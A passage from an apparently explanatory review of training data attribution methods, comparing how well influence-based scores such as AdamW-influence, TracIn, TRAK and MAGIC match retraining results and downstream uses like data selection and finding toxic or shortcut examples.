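On the fully connected network, Deng and colleagues also measured where SGD-influence's errors came from. After they corrected the optimizer, nearly all the remaining error was in the estimated shift in the parameters. Very little came from using the target loss's slope to convert that shift into a change in loss, which was the only source of error in our one-parameter example. The scores were worst at high learning rates, and correcting the optimizer helped least there because it accounted for a smaller share of the error.

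They attribute the error in the shift to the first-order expansion. But AdamW-influence also replaces the Hessian with products of gradients, and their comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. The convolutional network's results suggest the expansion is not the only problem, because its correlation stopped improving below a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, where the expansion should be very accurate. One likely reason is that its scores used only a random selection of the parameters.

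### Estimating the error without a replay

Since replays are expensive, Deng and colleagues derived an estimate of which scores have the largest errors. It uses quantities that AdamW-influence already computes, plus one extra product with the Hessian at each step. The error added to parameter $i$ at step $t$ is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t \left( \frac{\lVert \dot{w}_t \rVert^2}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_{t,i}}} + \frac{[K_t \dot{w}_t]_i^2}{\hat{v}_{t,i}} \right).$$

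Here $\dot{w}_t$ is the estimated shift in the parameters, $K_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss, and $\hat{v}_{t,i}$ is Adam's bias-corrected average of squared gradients. The first term arises because the curvature changes as the parameters move, and the second comes from Adam's divisor. Doubling the shift quadruples both terms, and the errors build up over the remaining steps.

To test the estimate, Deng and colleagues replayed training without each of the 4,992 MNIST images, for both networks and at two learning rates. The estimated and measured errors had rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.89. The estimate worked even at a learning rate of 10⁻³, where the scores were poor, so engineers could use it to flag the least reliable scores.

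However, the formula leaves out constants, so it ranks errors without giving their size. It also estimates the error in the parameters, and that error may be large in directions that hardly affect the target loss. Examples that shift the parameters more will tend to have larger errors. Deng and colleagues don't compare their estimate with a simpler signal, such as the size of the shift, so we don't know how much the formula adds. They tested it only on MNIST.

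### The linear datamodeling score

The most widely used direct check trains new models on random parts of the data. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) because they wanted a test that was not tied to one application. Let $\tau_i$ be the score of training example $i$ for a target $z'$, and let $f(S_j)$ be the output on $z'$ of a model trained on the random subset $S_j$. The LDS for that target is

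$$\text{LDS}(z') = \rho\Big( \big(f(S_1), \ldots, f(S_m)\big),\; \big(\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_1} \tau_i, \ldots, \sum_{i \in S_m} \tau_i\big) \Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Researchers usually average it over many targets.

Suppose the engineers have four emails with scores of 5, 3, 1 and −2 for making the filter recognize a particular scam. They train filters on four different pairs of emails and record how strongly each one classifies the scam as spam:

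| Emails used | Summed scores | Predicted rank | Measured output | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

The scores put the first two pairs in the wrong order, which gives an LDS of 0.8. Multiplying every score by 100 wouldn't change the LDS. This is a problem because influence function estimates for removing groups of examples can rank the groups well and still have large absolute errors, as *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

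*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) computed the LDS for GPT-2 Small by training 100 models from scratch, each on a random half of the data. If one full training run took four GPU-days, 100 runs on half the data would take about 200 GPU-days. A team could reuse those models to test any number of attribution methods and targets, but would have to train new ones if it changed the architecture or the optimizer.

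A method's settings can also change its LDS considerably. Using 50 retrained models per experiment, Wang and colleagues found that increasing one setting of an influence-function method a hundredfold tripled its LDS. The best settings varied between data sets and models. A low LDS may therefore result only from badly chosen settings.

### Noise in the retrained models

With 100 subsets, the LDS for a single target has a standard error of about 0.1 if the scores are uninformative. Averaging over many targets reduces the noise. In the GPT-2 experiment by Li and colleagues, TracIn had an average LDS of 0.063 over 487 passages, with a margin of error of 0.009. That is about what we would expect if the 487 results were independent, but they all came from the same 100 models. Some of their errors could therefore be shared, and another 100 subsets might change the average by more than 0.009.

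Random choices during training add more noise. Park and colleagues point out that attribution, by definition, cannot explain differences between models that come only from the random seed. An LDS test suffers less from this noise than leave-one-out retraining does, because removing half the data usually changes the model much more than removing one example. Still, we saw from Vary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements that even perfect scores would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with single runs. Averaging several models per subset would raise that limit, but reaching 0.9 would take about 15 models per subset, or 1,500 for 100 subsets.

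### Why the LDS suits training-time scores poorly

The LDS measures how well training-time scores, which describe one run, predict the results of other runs. A's extra credit for coming first could lower the LDS even though it is correct for the original run. When training makes a fixed number of passes, halving the data also halves the number of updates, so a score based on dropping one example from one update is used to predict the result of a run with half as many updates.

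Published LDS figures for TracIn can also be misleading. Li and colleagues used only the final checkpoint, so their figure of 0.063 doesn't measure how well TracIn performs with checkpoints from the whole run.

The LDS also needs a separate set of scores for each target. In-Run Data Shapley's GPT-2 experiments used batches of 16, so scoring all 487 passages separately during training would mean processing about 30 targets for every training example. The average loss over the passages could be used as a single target instead, but that would give only one noisy correlation. Data value embedding and AdamW-influence are easier to test on many targets, because they don't need the targets during training.

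Another problem is the assumption that scores add up. Suppose a model can answer a question only if it has trained on all four relevant documents, and each training subset includes each document with probability one half. Even the best possible fixed scores would explain only about 27% of the variation in whether the model answers correctly.

In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) measured how much interactions matter by fitting two kinds of formula to retraining results. One gave each group of training examples a fixed score, and the other allowed interactions. When they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, the fixed scores explained 57.9% of the variation on new subsets, and the formula with interactions explained 66.8%. The difference was much larger on a reasoning task designed to contain strong interactions, where the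 formula with interactions reduced the prediction error by 89%.

Interactions may matter in pretraining too. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) trained language models with 50 million parameters on different subsets of web text. GRASP, which lowers its prediction for a subset whose examples resemble one another, had an average LDS of 0.361, compared with 0.174 for TracIn and 0.118 for TRAK. It also scores individual examples differently, so interactions may not explain the whole improvement. When Min and colleagues trained models on 30 of the subsets with three random seeds, GRASP still did clearly better than the next best method, with 0.414 against 0.235.

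The LDS also rarely tests the effect of removing all the examples that a method ranks highest, because its subsets are random. If a model learns a fact from ten documents, a random half of the data leaves out all ten only about once in a thousand times. Park and colleagues therefore also removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest for a set of facts and fine-tuned a language model on the rest. The model became 34% less accurate on those facts. Removing the documents that state the facts, or the ones that BM25 ranked highest, lowered accuracy by only 10% to 17%. (The paper's text and chart give slightly different figures.) TRAK had found documents that the model's accuracy depended on, including some that a fact-tracing test would count as wrong.

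### When direct checks disagree

Li and colleagues also tested the scores by adding training instead of removing data. For each of the 487 passages, they trained the finished GPT-2 for one more step on the 128 highest-scoring training examples and measured how much better it predicted the passage.

| Method | LDS | Improvement after one more step |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, final checkpoint only | 0.063 | 4.66 |
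| LoGRA | 0.114 | 6.34 |
| TRAK | 0.127 | 7.77 |
| EK-FAC | 0.151 | 5.54 |

LoGRA, like EK-FAC, is a fast version of influence functions. Random examples gave an improvement of 0.39, so all four methods found useful text. But EK-FAC had the highest LDS and only the third-largest improvement. The two checks use different changes to the data and different amounts of training, so we have no reason to expect them to agree on the best method. Because of this specification mismatch, described earlier, we learn little from the phrase "validated against retraining" unless we know which retraining the researchers did.

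### MAGIC and near-exact attribution

*MAGIC* avoids several of these problems by attributing the behaviour of one fixed training run. It gives every training example a weight, 1 if the example is used normally and 0 if it is removed. It differentiates through the whole run to find how a slight change in each weight would change the final model's output. AdamW-influence estimates much the same thing, but it approximates the curvature and usually ignores most of the parameters.

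To test MAGIC's predictions, the researchers removed small random parts of the data and retrained with everything else unchanged. The predictions matched the measured outputs almost perfectly, and the comparison methods did far worse. This is strong evidence that near-exact attribution is possible for a single training set-up. It also means that the other methods' low scores can't be entirely due to neural networks being too unpredictable.

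An exact derivative still approximates the effect of removing an example, as the one-parameter example showed. The prediction is accurate only when removing the data changes the training run slightly. Heidari and colleagues also note that adding up MAGIC's scores to predict the effect of removing a group ignores interactions between the examples in it.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. For each target, the software has to work backwards through every update, recovering the parameters as it goes, so even one target takes more computation than the original training run. That might be acceptable for auditing one important output, but not for scoring data routinely.

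MAGIC could also help researchers test methods that need less compute. It gives the derivative for every training example in one calculation, whereas a replay checks only one example. Applying it to the MNIST runs of Deng and colleagues would show how much of AdamW-influence's error comes from approximating the curvature and how much comes from assuming that the effect of slightly changing an example's weight predicts the effect of removing the example completely.

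### From small models to large ones

Retraining a frontier language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so the evidence has to come from smaller models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025) found in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that the choice of training data generally affects small and large language models in similar ways. This supports using small models to predict how a change in the overall mix of data would affect a large one.

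Results from small models are weaker evidence about how individual documents affect a large model. A large model may learn a fact from a single document that a small model can't learn at all. The trajectory-specific effect of a document also can't carry over directly, because it is specific to one run of one model.

Even if data did affect both models in the same way, an attribution method could be accurate for the small model and inaccurate for the large one. The replay results suggest that the number of parameters matters less than how the model was trained. GPT-2 has nearly 10,000 times as many parameters as the fully connected MNIST network, but AdamW-influence reached a correlation of 0.672 on GPT-2 with 48 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and only 0.294 on the smaller network with 78 updates at the same rate. The tasks were different, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect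 of model size. But within the MNIST network, changing the learning rate moved the correlation from 0.205 to 0.948.

Long runs are therefore probably the largest gap in the evidence. The replay checks on language models covered fewer than 100 updates, while In-Run Data Shapley's main GPT-2 experiment had 20,000. A check on a small model would be more relevant if it kept the large model's learning rates and number of updates.

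Researchers could also run some replays on the large model itself. If they drop an example 100 updates before the end of a 20,000-update run, the replay takes 0.5% of the original computation, so 200 such checks would take about as much computation as one full run. But the effects of these late examples are the easiest to predict, so good results for them would not show that the scores of early examples are right.

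## Whether direct checks and downstream tests agree

Few researchers have run both a direct check and a downstream test on the same attribution methods, and even fewer have run both on the same trained model. The existing comparisons use small models and differ in design. The two kinds of test favour the same method in most of these comparisons, but not all.

### SGD scores for a model trained with AdamW

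Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW but scored its training data with formulas derived for SGD. They defended this choice by writing that the SGD proxy "has proved to be effective in our experiment", referring to the faster training on the cleaned Pile and the high ranks of the original texts in the paraphrase test. They had no Adam version of the scores to compare with.

Later direct checks showed that the SGD scores were much less accurate than scores that account for Adam. Ding and colleagues measured one-step updates and found that the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.843 with the true changes in loss, compared with 0.999 for the Adam formula. The SGD formula's correlation also varied more across learning rates. In replays, Deng and colleagues found a wider gap for SGD-influence, a different method that makes the same assumption about the optimizer.

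These checks don't overturn the Pile result, because selection can work well with imperfect scores. Suppose the scores and the true one-step effects both follow bell curves, and we remove the lowest-scoring 16% of passages using scores with a correlation of 0.843. The true effects of the removed passages would then average 84% as far below the overall mean as they would if the scores were perfect. About a third of the removed passages would fall outside the true lowest 16%, but nearly all would still be worse than average. By this estimate, near-perfect scores would increase the benefit of cleaning by less than a fifth, a difference that a single pair of training runs could easily fail to detect.

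A direct check therefore revealed an error that a successful downstream test did not. This doesn't mean the SGD scores were useless. The direct checks used other runs, so they don't show how accurate the scores were for the GPT-2 run. Nobody has scored that run with the Adam formula and cleaned the Pile again.

Ding and colleagues' pruning experiment can't fill this gap, because they used the SGD scores only for models they trained with SGD. But they applied both formulas to DistilGPT-2 in the paraphrase test. The Adam formula did much better, which agrees with the direct check.

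### Looking K steps ahead

Deng and colleagues tested both the fidelity of AdamW-influence and its use in selecting data. To compare online with offline selection, they describe both in terms of a horizon $K$, the number of later updates through which a score follows an example's effect. At step $t$, the score of candidate $z$ for a target $z'$ is

$$s_t^{(K)}(z) = \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \dot{w}_{t+K+1}(z),$$

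where $\dot{w}_{t+K+1}(z)$ is the estimated shift in the parameters, $K$ updates later, from leaving $z$ out of step $t$. A positive score means that $z$ helps. With $K = 0$, the score covers only the update that uses the example, as in GREATS without its adjustment for similar candidates. With $K = T - t - 1$, it follows the effect to the end of a run of $T$ steps.

In the earlier run with two updates, leaving out A shifts the parameter by −0.5 at first and by −0.25 after the update on B. The target's gradient is −1 when training reaches A, so A's score is 0.5 with $K = 0$ and 0.25 with $K = 1$. The longer horizon gives a lower score because it includes the update on B, which partly makes up for A's absence.

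Looking ahead also captures delayed effects under AdamW. With an averaging rate of 0.9, only a tenth of an example's gradient enters the momentum average at its own step. After ten more updates, about 69% of its eventual effect through momentum has reached the parameters. This delay affects all candidates in a batch about equally, so it changes the size of their scores more than their order.

Deng and colleagues compared online selection with AdamW-influence, online selection with SGD-influence, and offline selection with AdamW-influence. They trained two small networks on MNIST for 20 passes, keeping 32 of every 64 candidate images. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on two instruction datasets, Alpaca and Tulu 3, drawing eight candidates at a time. They trained all the models with AdamW.

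Online selection worked better with AdamW-influence than with SGD-influence in all four settings. Matching the formula to the optimizer also improved fidelity in every replay experiment, so the direct check and the downstream test agree here. Online AdamW-influence matched or beat the offline version with horizons of 10 and 5 for the two MNIST networks and 2 for Llama.

The Tulu 3 experiments cover more variations. The target was 16 TyDiQA examples, and training either updated the whole model or used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The table gives perplexity on TyDiQA's test set. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

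| Selection method | Whole model, keep 50% | Whole model, keep 80% | LoRA, keep 50% | LoRA, keep 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD-influence, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Online AdamW-influence did best in every column, but its lead over the offline version was often small. With LoRA and half the data, it led by 0.104, about three times the variation between runs. When Deng and colleagues kept 80% of the data, it led by only 0.006 and 0.013, well within that variation. A selection method has less room to help when it discards only a fifth of the candidates.

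None of these comparisons includes random selection or training on all the data, so they rank the methods against one another but don't show whether any of them improved the model.

### Why a short horizon might select better data

Deng and colleagues argue that online selection has an advantage because error builds up over later updates, and a score that covers only the next few steps accumulates little of it. In their replays, the latest examples were the easiest to rank, which supports the premise that error builds up.

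The offline scores in the selection experiments were probably quite inaccurate. On the fully connected MNIST network, AdamW-influence had a correlation of only 0.205 with the replayed effects after 78 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻³. The selection experiment used the same learning rate for about 1,560 updates. Deng and colleagues didn't measure fidelity in these longer runs, and they never compared a $K$-step score with the measured effect $K$ steps later.

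Online and offline selection differ in more than their horizon. Online scores suit the current model, while offline scores come from a finished run and may not suit every stage of a new one.

Online selection can also train on more of the images. Over 20 passes through MNIST, it can skip an image in one pass and choose it in the next, whereas offline selection trains on the same half throughout. The added variety could improve the online model even if the online scores were no more accurate than the offline ones.

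The online methods also got more tuning. Deng and colleagues tried several horizons for them and reported the one with the best validation performance. Offline selection has no horizon to tune, so it did not get this advantage.

The TracIn results in the table suggest that accumulated error isn't the whole explanation. TracIn doesn't follow an example's effects through later updates, so its scores don't accumulate this error. Like online SGD-influence, it also assumes SGD. Yet offline selection with TracIn did worse than online selection with SGD-influence in all four columns, by 0.12 or more in three. Choosing data during the run seems to help in itself, although a poor choice of checkpoints could also have weakened TracIn.

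Researchers could separate these explanations by computing scores with several horizons along the same finished run, selecting data offline with each, and training new models. If accumulated error is the main problem, the shorter horizons should produce better models in this offline test too.

Deng and colleagues varied the horizon on its own for online selection, using the fully connected MNIST network. Of the horizons 2, 5, 10 and 25, the best was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. This fits their explanation, because smaller updates add less error at each step, so scores can use a longer horizon. At the lowest learning rate, the best horizon may be longer than 25, the largest they tried.

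The pattern comes from one small network, though. If the best of the four horizons were random at each of the three learning rates, the three best horizons would rise in this way one time in sixteen. Even if the pattern is real, the Taylor expansion may not be the only source of the error. A $K$-step score depends on the next $K$ batches, which online selection hasn't chosen yet, and the published pseudo-code doesn't specify what takes their place. The score also multiplies a future change in the parameters by the target's current gradient. In the two-update example, A's score with $K = 1$ is 0.25, but leaving A out raises the final loss by only 0.09375.

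Deng and colleagues expect offline selection to remain competitive with small learning rates, in short runs and late in fine-tuning. In their replays, the scores were also most accurate under these conditions.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the rewards that its own actions earn, so an example can change both the model and the data it collects later. *RL-IF* (2026) introduces scores that follow these longer-term effects. To check the scores directly, it trained models to control two simulated robots, then retrained them without each of 100 random sets of 4,096 samples in turn. The new scores predicted the resulting changes in performance much better than TracIn did.

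This result is compatible with the success of short horizons in data selection. Someone choosing the next batch doesn't need to predict the finished model, and can soon score new candidates with an updated model.

### Synthetic tables with a known origin

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) compared a removal test with a test of whether attribution finds the expected kind of data. They used a tabular foundation model, which predicts the missing labels in a table from the labelled rows supplied with it. Such models learn mostly from artificial tables, each a small classification task.

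Their generator records how it made each task, including whether it added missing values or a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label without reflecting the real relationship. They created 5,000 tasks, trained a small model on them, and tested it on 22 real data sets. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, which for two classes is the chance that the model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one.

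Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence-function scores and retraining lowered the average ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing random sets of the same size lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four sets. Removing the lowest-scoring 5% raised it by 0.003. All models trained for the same number of updates, so the differences did not come from shorter training.

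The evidence is good but not overwhelming, because the drop of 0.013 is less than three standard deviations from the average for random removal. Removing the top 10% lowered ROC-AUC by 0.012, slightly less than removing the top 5% did, even though the larger set contains the smaller one. Differences of a few thousandths may therefore be noise.

Bouadi and colleagues also measured performance on data with shortcuts and checked whether the tasks with the highest scores for that behaviour contained shortcuts. They then compared the effect of removing high-scoring shortcut tasks with that of removing the same number of shortcut tasks at random. The last column of the table shows ordinary performance.

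| Method | Shortcut tasks in the top 5%, relative to chance | Extra loss from removing top shortcut tasks | Extra loss from removing the top 10% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1.60 times | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| TracIn | 1.81 times | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 1.10 times | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Representation similarity | 1.00 times | −0.002 | −0.005 |

TracIn was better at finding shortcut tasks, but influence functions were better at finding tasks whose removal mattered. Bouadi and colleagues conclude that the two tests measure different properties. That must be right in principle, because a task's record describes how the generator made it, not what the model learned from it. A similar split appeared in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, where averaging only the top tokens greatly improved the recall of known sources but hardly changed the result of a removal test.

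The differences behind the reversal are small. If a fifth of all tasks had shortcuts, the top 250 would contain about 90 shortcut tasks for TracIn and 80 for influence functions. The removal figures are also close. The abstract gives losses of 0.043 for targeted removal and 0.016 for random removal, a gap of 0.027, while the table gives a gap of 0.030. Bouadi and colleagues don't report how much the shortcut results vary between runs. Both tests rank the other methods in the same order, with TRAK third and representation similarity last.

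The removal test may also have favored influence functions because it is closer to what they estimate. The model saw each task about 24 times on average, and the test removed a task from every pass, whereas TracIn estimates the effect of each appearance in the original run.

### Downstream tests that disagree with one another

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared attribution methods on three language-model tasks: selecting training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. They omitted leave-one-out retraining and the LDS because of the computation required and because they consider such tests insufficient for judging a method's usefulness. The benchmark can't directly show whether fidelity predicts usefulness, but it does show how much the ranking of methods depends on the task.

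The table gives some of the results for models with 8 billion parameters. For data selection, the figures are percent accuracy on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning (BBH) after fine-tuning on the chosen data. For toxic examples, they are areas under the precision-recall curve, and for facts, they are recall among the top 50 examples.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Toxic examples | Toxic examples, with safe refusals added | Facts |
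|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of three) | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | | | |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | | | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| GradSim | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |

GradSim and LESS did worse than the average random selection on all three accuracy tests, sometimes only slightly, and required about 11 times the computation. A weighted version of representation similarity did best on MMLU (62.4%) and BBH (66.9%). The three random selections ranged from 59.4% to 60.9% on MMLU, so many of the smaller differences mean little.

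In the toxicity tests, fewer than 100 unsafe examples were hidden among about 10,000 others, so a random ranking would score below 0.01. All the methods in the table scored far higher. Their scores fell sharply when the harmless data included safe refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. The score of WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe text, hardly changed, at 0.827 without the refusals and 0.817 with them. LESS did better than GradSim without the refusals and worse with them, so a small change to the data reversed their order.

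The fact-tracing test replaced names in the supporting documents with wrong but related ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to make word matching less useful. On this test, GradSim did about twice as well as BM25 and matched representation similarity. Jiao and colleagues also retrained the model without the documents that the methods ranked highest. They report that removing the documents found by attribution changed the model's factual answers the most, so the removal test confirmed the ranking for this task.

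Rankings also changed during a single pretraining run. Jiao and colleagues took a model with 1 billion parameters after 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and trained it for 200 more steps on data chosen by each method. The average accuracies over seven tasks were:

| Method | After 10,000 steps | After 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 |
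| GradSim | 47.56 | 50.26 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 |

MATES came first at the earlier checkpoint and last among the scoring methods at the later one. The classifier, which rates how educational a text is without using the model, came second and then first. But the scoring methods were less than 0.3 points apart at the earlier checkpoint, which is too close to rank them.

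The comparison with random selection is also uneven. Jiao and colleagues mixed some randomness into each method's choices and reported results for the best amount, but random selection has no such setting to tune. They found that with too much or too little randomness, an attribution method could do worse than random selection, so part of the apparent advantage may come from picking the best of several results.

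These rankings disagree with one another, so no single measure of fidelity could agree with all of them. A method that accurately predicts the loss on a factual question may be poor at predicting which instructions will make a model better at math.

### Scores from models that never saw the data

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* reports the LDS alongside two downstream tests, one of finding mislabelled examples and one of selecting data. It examines how well outsiders can attribute the behaviour of a model whose parameters they can't see. One approach is to train a substitute model on the same data and compute the attribution scores from it.

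A substitute model gave scores close to the original's when both belonged to the same family of architectures, even if they differed in size. A substitute with a different architecture failed, even when the researchers trained it to imitate the original's outputs. They also found that models with no training on the data set still gave informative scores across a range of tasks.

That finding limits what we can conclude when the tests agree. A model that has not trained on the data can be used to find examples that resemble the target or have unusual labels, which may help with both the LDS and data selection. If its scores pass both kinds of test, the tests show only that the scores contain useful information about the data.

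The study notes that the LDS can't evaluate attribution for a specific checkpoint. Offline selection has the same weakness, since it also tests scores on new models. For someone who wants to explain one released model, agreement between the LDS and offline selection is therefore weaker evidence than replaying that model's training.

### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

The table lists the comparisons that have results from both direct checks and downstream tests. The two results for the horizon come from different studies that used very different models.

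| What the researchers compared | Better in the direct check | Better in the other test | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD or Adam formula for In-Run Data Shapley | Adam (one-step effects) | Adam (finding a paraphrased text) | Yes |
| SGD-influence or AdamW-influence, for models trained with AdamW | AdamW-influence (replays) | AdamW-influence (online selection) | Yes |
| Attribution or simpler retrieval, for altered facts | Attribution (removal) | Mostly attribution (recall) | Mostly |
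| TRAK or TracIn, for shortcut tasks | TracIn (removal) | TracIn (finding shortcut tasks) | Yes |
| Influence functions or TracIn, for shortcut tasks | Influence functions (removal) | TracIn (finding shortcut tasks) | No |
| Short or long horizon | Long (LDS in reinforcement learning) | Short to moderate (online selection) | No |

Direct checks and downstream tests agree most clearly about the optimizer, where the difference in fidelity was often large. In the GPT-2 replays, AdamW-influence had about twice the correlation of SGD-influence. If the benefit of selection grows in proportion to the correlation, as in the bell-curve example, a difference of that size should be visible in the finished model. When two methods are almost equally accurate, other factors, such as the variety of the chosen data or the random seed, can determine which one does better downstream.

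Noise in the retrained models can also create apparent disagreements. Vary and colleagues derive a correction that estimates what the LDS would be without the randomness of training. Based on their earlier measurements, even perfect attribution scores would correlate at about 0.48 with single runs on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on QNLI. A method with an LDS of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 has therefore reached 83% of the maximum, while one with an LDS of 0.60 on QNLI has reached only 65%. If the first method also selected data better, the uncorrected LDS values would wrongly suggest that the two tests disagree.

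Within one set of retrained models, this noise lowers every method's score by about the same proportion. It can reverse the ranking of two methods with similar scores, but it doesn't systematically favour either one.

The LDS and data selection can disagree even without noise. The LDS uses random subsets, while selection trains on the subset with the highest scores. That subset may be a poor choice if its examples overlap, as with the three clients earlier. Heidari and colleagues therefore evaluate selection separately, by training on the chosen groups of data and measuring the result.
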